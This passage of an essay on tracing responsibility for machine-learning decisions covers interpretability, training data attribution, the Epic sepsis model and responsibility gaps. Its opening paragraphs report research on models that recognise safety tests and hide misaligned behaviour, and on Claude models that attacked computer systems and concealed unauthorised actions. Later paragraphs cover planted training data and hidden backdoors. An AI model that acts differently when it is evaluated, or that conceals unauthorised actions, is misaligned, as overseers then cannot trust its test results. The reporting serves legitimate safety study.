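The team now favours narrower tasks with results it can check, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This explained part of the suspiciously good result, even though they understood very little of the model.

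A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, citing Newton and Darwin. That is a fair worry about a whole field following DeepMind's advice, but it does not show that complete explanation is achievable.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of network mechanisms and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and some of the team's work investigates what in the situation drove such decisions. Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more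 problems than its predecessors without writing its reasoning down.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one of Anthropic's newer tools, which describes a language model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. The researchers trained one model to describe another's internal values and a second to rebuild those values from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented itself as being under evaluation without mentioning it. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward truthful description, the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

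Nick Cammarata, who helped make the original case for superposition and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the pessimism rests on a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that researchers can read most neurons directly, and that much of the apparent jumble comes from neurons starting to respond to related things as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

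Cammarata's clearest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that helped persuade the field that neurons were unreadable. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak responses and what one counts as a single job.

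*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, has firmer measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each input, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main layers, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those responses could repair.

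The 95% is weaker evidence than the 73%, because random text seldom resembles whatever a neuron responds to, whereas a vague description would not be enough to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word. Both figures favour strong responses, which matter most to the output. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Work outside Goodfire supports the same conclusion. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons account for a model's behaviour about as compactly as sparse autoencoder features do. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to the password-cracking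 program John the Ripper and to the Gospel of John, and in both cases it contributes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Readable neurons already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than detectors trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model through further training.

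The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. DeepMind's disappointment was largely with sparse autoencoders, and Cammarata would say those were the wrong thing to study. His evidence, with the separate results from Arora and from Shone and Dunlap, makes a good case that individual neurons are far more readable than researchers believed in 2023. But DeepMind's team had also pointed to long chains of reasoning and to agents that act over many steps, and a readable neuron is only a small part of such a process. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to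 carry over.

### A mechanism is not a reason

Researchers may one day be able to give the complete mechanism behind any output, as optimists expect. They already can for the small loan network, where the arithmetic shows that unit 2's contribution determined the outcome, but not that anybody intended it to.

A model's mechanism is sometimes evidence of someone's intention. If an auditor found that a lender's model refused everyone whose form contained a certain odd phrase, the auditor would naturally suspect that somebody had planted the rule. Proving it would take emails, training records or a confession, because the same weights could in principle have come from an accident in the data.

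An explanation worked out after a refusal shows what caused it, but blame depends on what the developer knew, or could reasonably have found out, before release. Better tools could increase how much a developer can find out in advance. If a developer could have found unit 2 in an afternoon and never looked, its ignorance would be a much weaker excuse, like that of the man in the gym who threw away the booklet about the equipment.

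The mechanism behind human decisions is opaque too. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* compares language models to the brain, which neuroscientists are far from fully decoding. Nobody can trace a loan officer's refusal through the officer's neurons, so it may seem unfair to demand such a trace from a model.

Loan applicants ask officers for reasons, not for an account of what their neurons did. An officer who says "your debts are too high" has given a reason that others can test. The applicant can show that the figure is wrong, or that the officer approved someone with larger debts last week, and the officer then has to defend the decision or change it. A stated reason is imperfect evidence of what went on in the officer's head, because people misreport their own motives, often sincerely, but it still commits the officer to a standard.

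A language model can also give a reason when asked, and the reason may be good. But if the applicant shows that it is bad, somebody at the lender has to decide whether the refusal stands.

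## Tracing a decision back to the training data

A model's weights come from its training examples, so another way to trace a refusal is to look for the examples that led to it. Researchers call this training data attribution. In the small loan network, one past borrower's repayment shifted the weights enough to get a different applicant approved. A refused applicant might want to know whether someone else's default had shifted the weights enough to get her refused.

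### Remove one example and retrain

The ideal test is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example from the training data, retraining the model from scratch, and seeing whether the output changes. Everything else has to stay the same, including the random starting weights and the order of the examples, because a different random start alone can change the decision for some people.

Someone could run this test on the loan network for every past borrower in an afternoon, but it is infeasible for large models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn grammar and checked their results by retraining 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. Although the models had only 67 million weights each, the retraining took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, with a typical run taking 23 hours. At that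 rate, removing each of the 2,442,181 training sentences in turn would keep one GPU busy for about 6,400 years.

The test can also mislead when examples are redundant. If fifty records all lead a model to penalize short stays at an address, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the other forty-nine remain. Under leave-one-out retraining, none of the fifty would appear to matter.

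### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining from the model that already exists. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. For a model trained on n examples, the estimate is:

- Change in the query when an example is removed ≈ 1/n × query's gradient × inverse Hessian × example's gradient

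The query is the quantity we want to trace, such as an applicant's score. It has to vary smoothly with the weights, so a bare "refuse" can't be the query. The query's gradient lists how much the query would change if each weight increased slightly. The training example's gradient lists how much the model's error on that example would change, which shows the direction in which the example pushed the weights.

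The Hessian is a table describing the curvature of the average training error, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. The inverse of the Hessian converts a pull into a movement. The same small pull moves the weights a long way where the error curve is nearly flat and hardly moves them where it is steep-sided. The 1/n is there because each example makes up one nth of the average.

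We can check the formula on a model with a single weight. Suppose the model predicts the same constant for everybody, the training data are 2, 4 and 9, and the error on each example is half the square of its distance from the constant. The average error is lowest at the mean, so training sets the constant to 5. If we remove the 9 and retrain, the constant becomes 3, the mean of 2 and 4, so the actual change is −2.

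The estimate uses the constant itself as the query, so the query's gradient is 1. The gradient of the error on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The Hessian is 1, because the slope of a half squared error rises by 1 when the constant rises by 1. The estimate is therefore 1/3 × 1 × 1 × (−4) = −4/3.

The formula gets the direction of the change right but makes the change a third too small. It takes the rate at which the constant begins to fall as the 9 loses weight, and assumes that rate stays the same. The fall speeds up because the total weight of the data also shrinks, so each further cut is a larger share of what remains. The constant is 4.2 when the 9 counts for half an example and 3 when it counts for nothing, while the formula gives about 4.33 and 3.67.

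With a thousand examples instead of three, the estimate for this kind of model would be 99.9% of the true change. The effect of removing a group of examples is harder to estimate. Removing both the 4 and the 9 leaves only the 2, a real change of −3, but the separate estimates are +1/3 and −4/3, which add up to −1. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the usual estimate can be inaccurate for groups. They propose a correction that brings it closer to the true change in linear models.

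Large networks add further problems. Developers usually stop training before the error reaches its lowest point, and the Hessian often has no proper inverse. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would also have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations, and even these take a lot of computation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ranking all the training data for a single query would take about as much computation as training the model did.

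The accuracy of these estimates varies widely. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a related family of methods, which follow an example's effect through the steps of training. They compared the estimates with what happened when they left an example out of one step. The rank correlation for their improved method ranged from 0.09 to 0.84 and was lower at higher learning rates. Earlier versions did worse, partly because their formulas assumed a simpler training procedure than the one most developers now use.

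### What the influential examples contain

A good estimate should also pick out examples that are relevant to the output. This is hard to check because nobody usually knows which examples a model learned something from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they could be fairly confident that the removed sentences had made the difference. They then checked how many of the ten sentences estimated to be most influential contained the chosen pattern or fact.

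They trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, the fragments into which software splits text, and compared three methods. Gradient similarity ignores the Hessian, while TrackStar and K-FAC approximate it in different ways. For grammar, the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens gave these results:

| Property | Example | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
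| "There" with a word of quantity | There are few cars | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Questions with "which" and a noun | Which girls ran? | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 12% | 20% | 30% |

Most of the other influential sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". But a keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, where the influence methods did worst. The percentages also come from a favourable set-up, in which the researchers compared each correct sentence with an almost identical wrong one.

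Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on openly licensed text, at best 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For one trained on Wikipedia, the best result was 26%. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half, such as Paris but not France.

Flaws in the methods may not fully explain this. Of the facts that its training data supported, the Wikipedia model got about 660 right. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and without many that mentioned only one half, it still got about 400 of those right. The filters probably missed some sentences, but a model can also predict a fact from looser associations.

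Earlier studies had similar trouble. Ruis and colleagues looked for the documents that most influenced a model's answers to factual questions. The top 500 documents included one containing the answer for 55% of the questions they asked a model with 7 billion weights, and for 30% of those they asked a model with 35 billion. These figures may somewhat understate how well the method works, because the researchers could search only a sample of 5 million documents, which may not have included the right one. They also asked the larger model more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

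Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a model's whole training set of 365 million passages. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, placing one in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for their own method, TrackStar. But TrackStar was better at finding passages that influenced the model. When they trained the model for one more step on the passages each method had found, TrackStar's raised the probability of the correct answer about 2.5 times as much as keyword search's did.

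The training text that influences a model's answer can be surprising. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked as most influential was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had apparently linked the name to Ethiopia.

Wrong answers matter more to someone a system has harmed. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of them and found a passage that supported the model's answer in only 28.5% of cases. Many of those answers were arguably right, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". For most of the others, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. If so, many errors can't be traced to a false statement in the training data.

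Better methods may fix some of these failures. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each fact. A method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources when one document taught each fact, but under 10% when fifty did. Usually only a few words in a document held the evidence, and the standard score averaged them with the rest. Counting only the highest-scoring words and changing the measure of error raised the share of sources recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

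The choice of method still affects the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven base models. Some methods use gradients, and others use a model's internal values, similarity of meaning or shared words. Methods of different types ranked the training examples very differently. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, much as a lender can when explaining a refusal. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., June 2026) still called the whole task "a fundamental open problem".

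### What a perfect trace would contain

Suppose researchers solved all of this and could correctly tell the refused applicant how much each training example affected her score. If the lender had trained the model on its own records, she would receive a list of perhaps several hundred thousand past borrowers, most of whom had barely affected her score. If the lender used a language model, the list would also include a large part of the internet.

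There is good evidence that influence can be spread this thinly. When the models that Ruis and colleagues studied did simple mathematics, they relied less on any single document than when they recalled facts, and the same documents tended to help with many different problems. In the grammar study, typically only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the relevant construction. Dai and colleagues then removed 60,000 influential sentences that did not contain it. Removing these sentences, which seemed irrelevant individually, lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing similar sentences at random.

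One borrower on the applicant's list defaulted years ago, soon after moving house. His record made the model slightly harsher on people who have lived only a short time at their address, so in the widest sense he is a cause of her refusal. But he had no control over the model, did not know it would exist, and the record of his default is accurate, so it would be absurd to blame him. The same is true of nearly everyone else on the list, and adding their contributions together does not make any of them blameworthy.

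Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame" by picking out the wrong data, but here the blame would be unwarranted even though the functions picked out the right data.

The list could still help her if it showed a pattern. If most of the records that counted against her came from a single branch, or from the worst year of a recession, she could ask who thought they were a fair basis for judging her. But any blame would then fall on the person who chose the records, not on the borrowers in them.

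### Mislabelled and planted examples

Sometimes a decision can be traced through the data to a person. Suppose the 9 in the small example was a typing error for 3. The correct data, 2, 4 and 3, would have given a constant of 3 instead of 5, so the error accounts for the whole difference. Koh and Liang list finding errors in datasets among the uses of influence functions, and anyone who ranked the three original examples by influence would look at the 9 first. A data-entry log might then show who typed it. That person may have made an honest mistake, though, and the more serious failure may be that nobody checked the entries.

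A planted example makes a much stronger case for blame, since whoever planted it controlled what they added and probably knew what it would do. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution can find such material. They further trained language models on small datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. This can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. When they removed the examples that attribution ranked highest and trained again, the bad behaviour fell substantially in every case. Their most successful method looked for examples that strengthened an internal pattern linked to the behaviour, instead of tracing a particular output.

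These conditions were unusually easy, because the datasets were small and half of each was bad. A careful attacker would plant far less and disguise it. Koh and Liang used influence functions to design attacks whose altered training images looked the same as the originals to a person. Yu's results suggest that a falsehood spread over fifty documents could be harder to trace than one planted in a single document, at least with the standard methods. An influence score identifies only a document, so an investigator would still need a record of who added it to the training data.

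## Tracing a decision to the people and firms behind the system

Someone who looks for the people behind a machine-learning decision usually finds too many of them. One team chooses the training data, another tests the model, and a customer buys it. The customer's managers decide how to use it, and their staff act on its outputs. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands" in computing. Many people contribute to an outcome, but perhaps none of them controls or foresees all of it.

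*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits for machine learning the four barriers to accountability she had warned about earlier. One is the problem of many hands. The other three are easier to address, because courts and regulators can refuse to tolerate them. Developers can excuse errors by treating bugs as an unavoidable part of software. People can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, as when a clerk tells a customer that the system won't allow a refund. Companies can claim the rights of owning software without accepting liability for the harm it does. Many hands is harder to deal with because everyone involved may truthfully say that the failure was not theirs alone.

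### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model to warn hospital staff of it early. Epic makes the patient-records software in 56% of American hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold.

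The first version of Epic's sepsis model used fairly simple mathematics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression, a single weighted formula of the kind that Catalan prisons use. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

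Someone at Epic had to decide what would count as sepsis in those records. Tech Brew (2021), citing the medical news site STAT, reports that Epic trained the model to flag when doctors would bill for sepsis treatment, which isn't always when symptoms first appear. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. A high score could therefore mean that a doctor had already noticed the problem.

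Hospitals had reasons to adopt the model besides its accuracy. It ran inside software they already used. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* also describes STAT's finding that Epic paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that the model helped clinicians save lives, citing a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at one health system that used it. That fall is weak evidence by itself that the model saved lives, since hospitals often change several parts of sepsis care at once.

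Nobody clearly had the job of checking the model. Wong and colleagues say health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports a complaint from the researchers who later tested Epic's model that performance documents for proprietary models were confidential and not peer reviewed. Each hospital also needed an alert threshold, and Epic recommended a range. A lower threshold catches more patients but produces more false alarms. Doctors and nurses then had to decide what to do about each alert.

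In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis, and one in 38 involved sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. When a random patient with sepsis was compared with a random patient without it, the model had scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers called this substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported.

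Epic disputed the test, arguing in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the missed patients, and the 63% figure does not depend on the threshold. Epic also told Tech Brew that the researchers had left out the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before using the model.

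In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A later test supports his complaint. According to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment.

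### Who could have caught the fault

Epic had the first chance to find the fault, because it chose the billing codes and could have compared the scores with clinical signs of sepsis before release. Each hospital could then have run the model for a few months with the alerts switched off and counted how many sepsis patients it flagged in time. The Michigan researchers found the fault by comparing scores with patient records, without needing to know why any weight had the value it did.

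A check at one hospital would not have shown how well the system worked at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests of the first version ranged from 47% to 83%, and 47% is worse than guessing. Performance can also change over time. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

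The staff who received the alerts on a single ward could not easily tell that the model was missing two-thirds of cases. A nurse could see that most alerts were false, but a missed patient produced no alert.

Although many people were involved in this failure, we can still identify the choice that caused much of the trouble, the company that made that choice, and the check that many hospitals skipped. We cannot tell from the public accounts which individuals made these choices or what they knew at the time.

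Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same set of about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems. On the measure where the original had scored 63% in Michigan, the new version scored between 82% and 92%, and the original between 65% and 84%. Yet Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original, even though their managers had reason to know about its weaknesses.

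The new version needs local checks too. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected.

### Explaining another company's model

A hospital can test a model against its own patients' records, but explaining one particular decision requires evidence of how the system reached it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot for the privacy association IAPP, argues that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty. But that organisation often can't reconstruct the decision, because its software supplier, its cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the evidence.

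It can be hard to get an explanation even from the company that has the evidence. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but Dun & Bradstreet objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

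An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but the company gave CK no further information and the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. The information she already had was misleading. The company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the real assessment had led to her being refused.

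In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because the explanation had to be concise and one she could understand. The company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

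The applicant whom the small loan network refused might only need to know that two more years at her address would have got her the loan. She could use that to contest the decision or apply again, but not to find the people behind it.

The ruling also stops companies from ending the dispute just by claiming trade secrecy. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. This lets a judge check an explanation that CK cannot check herself.

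In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet had both the duty and the evidence, because it had calculated the score. If the phone company had instead run a model rented from a supplier, the phone company would normally have had the duty. It could not have pleaded complexity either, but the ruling would not have given it access to its supplier's files.

### Keeping records

Investigators can use logs, version histories and signed approvals to trace who decided what, and when, even if nobody can explain the model's weights. Some proposals also call for an AI "flight recorder" that would continuously save the system's inputs and internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct the minutes before an accident.

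Jankov and Piernot say that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds it applied. Suppliers also update the models they host, so without version records it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a contested result.

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis and the model never raised an alert. Good records could show much of what happened that night, but each would leave some question unanswered.

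| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Score log | The score was 5 and the threshold was 6 | Whether an alert would have saved the patient |
| Version history | Which formula was running | Why each factor had the weight it did |
| Signed approval | Who set the threshold at 6, and when | Whether they had good grounds |
| Alert history | Which staff had dismissed alerts for other patients | Whether they had time to check them |

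If the hospital had also kept the inputs, an engineer could rerun the same version and confirm the score. This would rule out tampering or a faulty connection, but it would not explain why an opaque model produced that score.

Records also tend to cover some people much better than others. Software can easily log when a nurse dismisses an alert, but a meeting where engineers choose a definition of sepsis may leave no record. An investigator who relies only on the logs is therefore likely to trace a decision to the nurse rather than the engineers.

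Records are most useful as evidence of what people knew. An email showing that a hospital's managers had read the Michigan study and kept the original model anyway would help far more in assigning blame than a complete account of the model's weights.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some systems no amount of record-keeping can help. Their theorem states that once AI agents are autonomous enough, there is no way of dividing responsibility that meets four conditions:

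- A participant can bear responsibility for an outcome only if their actions affect it.
- A participant's share cannot exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they knew and did.
- At least one participant must have more than a negligible share.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another, such as when a doctor's reaction to a model's advice changes what the model advises next. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One measures how far the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how far it forms its beliefs independently of the supervisor.

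If the least autonomous AI agent in a loop scores 0.7, then by the theorem there is some outcome that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 0.3, so nobody's share can exceed 30%. With three participants, the shares add up to 90% at most, leaving at least 10% unassigned. In a loop of n participants, the shares add up to less than 100% whenever the lowest autonomy score is above 1 − 1/n, which is two-thirds for a loop of three. An audit trail would not raise the shares, because it does not change what anyone could have foreseen.

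None of the three worked examples crosses this line. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a financial trading system 0.621, while a system for drafting government policy has no loop. The trading system crosses it only when Tibebu and Shemtaga increase its agents' autonomy. They also simulated 3,000 systems, but acknowledge that this tests whether their model is consistent, not whether it fits real organisations.

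The conditions are hard to accept, because the second and fourth can conflict even when no AI is involved. If a driver knowingly runs a red light, with a 10% chance of hitting someone, and injures a pedestrian, the second condition limits the driver's share of responsibility to 10%. The fourth requires the shares to add up to 100%, but nobody else did anything to cause the injury. The sensible conclusion is that the second condition is wrong, because knowingly taking a serious risk can make someone fully responsible for the result, even if it was unlikely.

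The fourth condition treats responsibility as a total to be divided into shares. This suits compensation, where the payments should add up to the loss, but not blame. If two people separately put a fatal dose of poison in the same glass, each is fully to blame for the death. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of the condition, but under that rule each defendant can owe the whole sum.

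The proof also has a gap. Its limit on how well people can foresee an outcome depends on how unpredictable the AI agents are, but people can often foresee an outcome from its usual frequency. If something happens 95% of the time, anyone who knows this can give it a probability of about 0.95, however little they understand the agents. An intermediate step in the appendix includes this frequency, but the final limit omits it.

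Even the hospital example passes only because, under the theorem, AI agents can bear responsibility. Two of the three participants in the hospital's loop are models, and the third is a doctor. If only people can be responsible, as Porter and colleagues hold, the doctor must bear 100% of the responsibility, but the theorem caps the doctor's share at 82.5%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have affected the outcome. Despite these objections, designers still have a good reason to follow their practical advice and avoid loops in which agents adapt to their reviewers' responses while a decision is under way, because such loops make it harder for people to foresee what a system will do.

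For tracing decisions, the proof's most serious omission is the people outside the loop. It takes each agent's way of behaving as given, so it does not count the engineers who trained an agent or the managers who deployed it as affecting the outcome. The first Epic model was part of a small loop, because a doctor's antibiotic order could raise the score that the doctor then saw. But Epic's staff, who were outside that loop, had chosen years earlier to define sepsis by billing codes.

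## Whether anyone is to blame when tracing fails

An investigator who cannot find a culprit may have missed one, or there may be none to find. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of someone who steps in chewing gum and will probably never learn who dropped it, though whoever did deserves a reprimand. Similarly, somebody at Epic chose the Epic Sepsis Model's billing codes, but readers of the public accounts can't tell who. Better records could identify that person, but they could not help if a machine did harm and nobody had done anything blameworthy. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether machine learning creates any.

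### Matthias's argument

Matthias introduced the term in 2004. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. It is just to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
2. The operator of a learning machine lacks this control and knowledge, because no manual can fix in advance what the machine will do.
3. The manufacturer lacks them too, because what the machine learned in use helped to shape its behaviour.
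4. Nobody else is a candidate for blame.
5. So when the machine does harm, it is unjust to blame anyone.

Matthias does not spell out that there are no other candidates, but the conclusion depends on it.

One of his examples is a Mars vehicle that steers itself. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it later avoids ground that looks hard to cross. One day it drives into a hole. The technician on Earth gave no command that led there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that ground that looks similar usually is similar. The vehicle acted partly on facts it gathered on Mars, which were not in its original program.

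The technician cannot call the vehicle defective either. A machine that learns by trial and error must sometimes try things that turn out badly, so Matthias regards its errors as a feature of the design. He also thinks we cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs could not explore planets or control traffic. He concludes that we must find a moral and legal way to deal with the gap, but does not say what it should be.

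### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about war and draws a stronger conclusion. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an AI system, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and makes no targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

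Sparrow accepts that a weapon's programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. If the weapon really makes its own choices, he thinks blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

An artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target, but the commanding officer's position is different because the aircraft, unlike a shell, can choose targets. The more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commanding officer for its choices.

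That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishing it means making it suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy. If it could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

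Sparrow also believes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because it would be unfair either to the victims, for whose deaths nobody would answer, or to an officer blamed for decisions outside the officer's control.

Sparrow's argument requires a very strong kind of autonomy. The aircraft he imagines acts on its own beliefs and values, and he accepts that the weapons of 2007 were more like artillery. A credit model with fixed weights does not choose its goals in this sense. By Sparrow's reasoning, whoever decides to use the model is responsible for its known error rate.

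### Whether a machine can take the blame

Some philosophers reject the premise that machines cannot be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses Sparrow's version of that premise. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, quote Daniel Tigard's suggestion that AI systems "can and should suffer the consequences" of harmful behaviour, in the sense that they might learn from their mistakes.

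Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, replies that retraining a model is like retraining a dangerous dog. Retraining may well prevent another attack, but it does not treat the dog as someone who ought to have known better. People who blame a wrongdoer want the wrongdoer to recognise the reasons not to do what they did, and penalising a model during training does not involve asking it to recognise such reasons.

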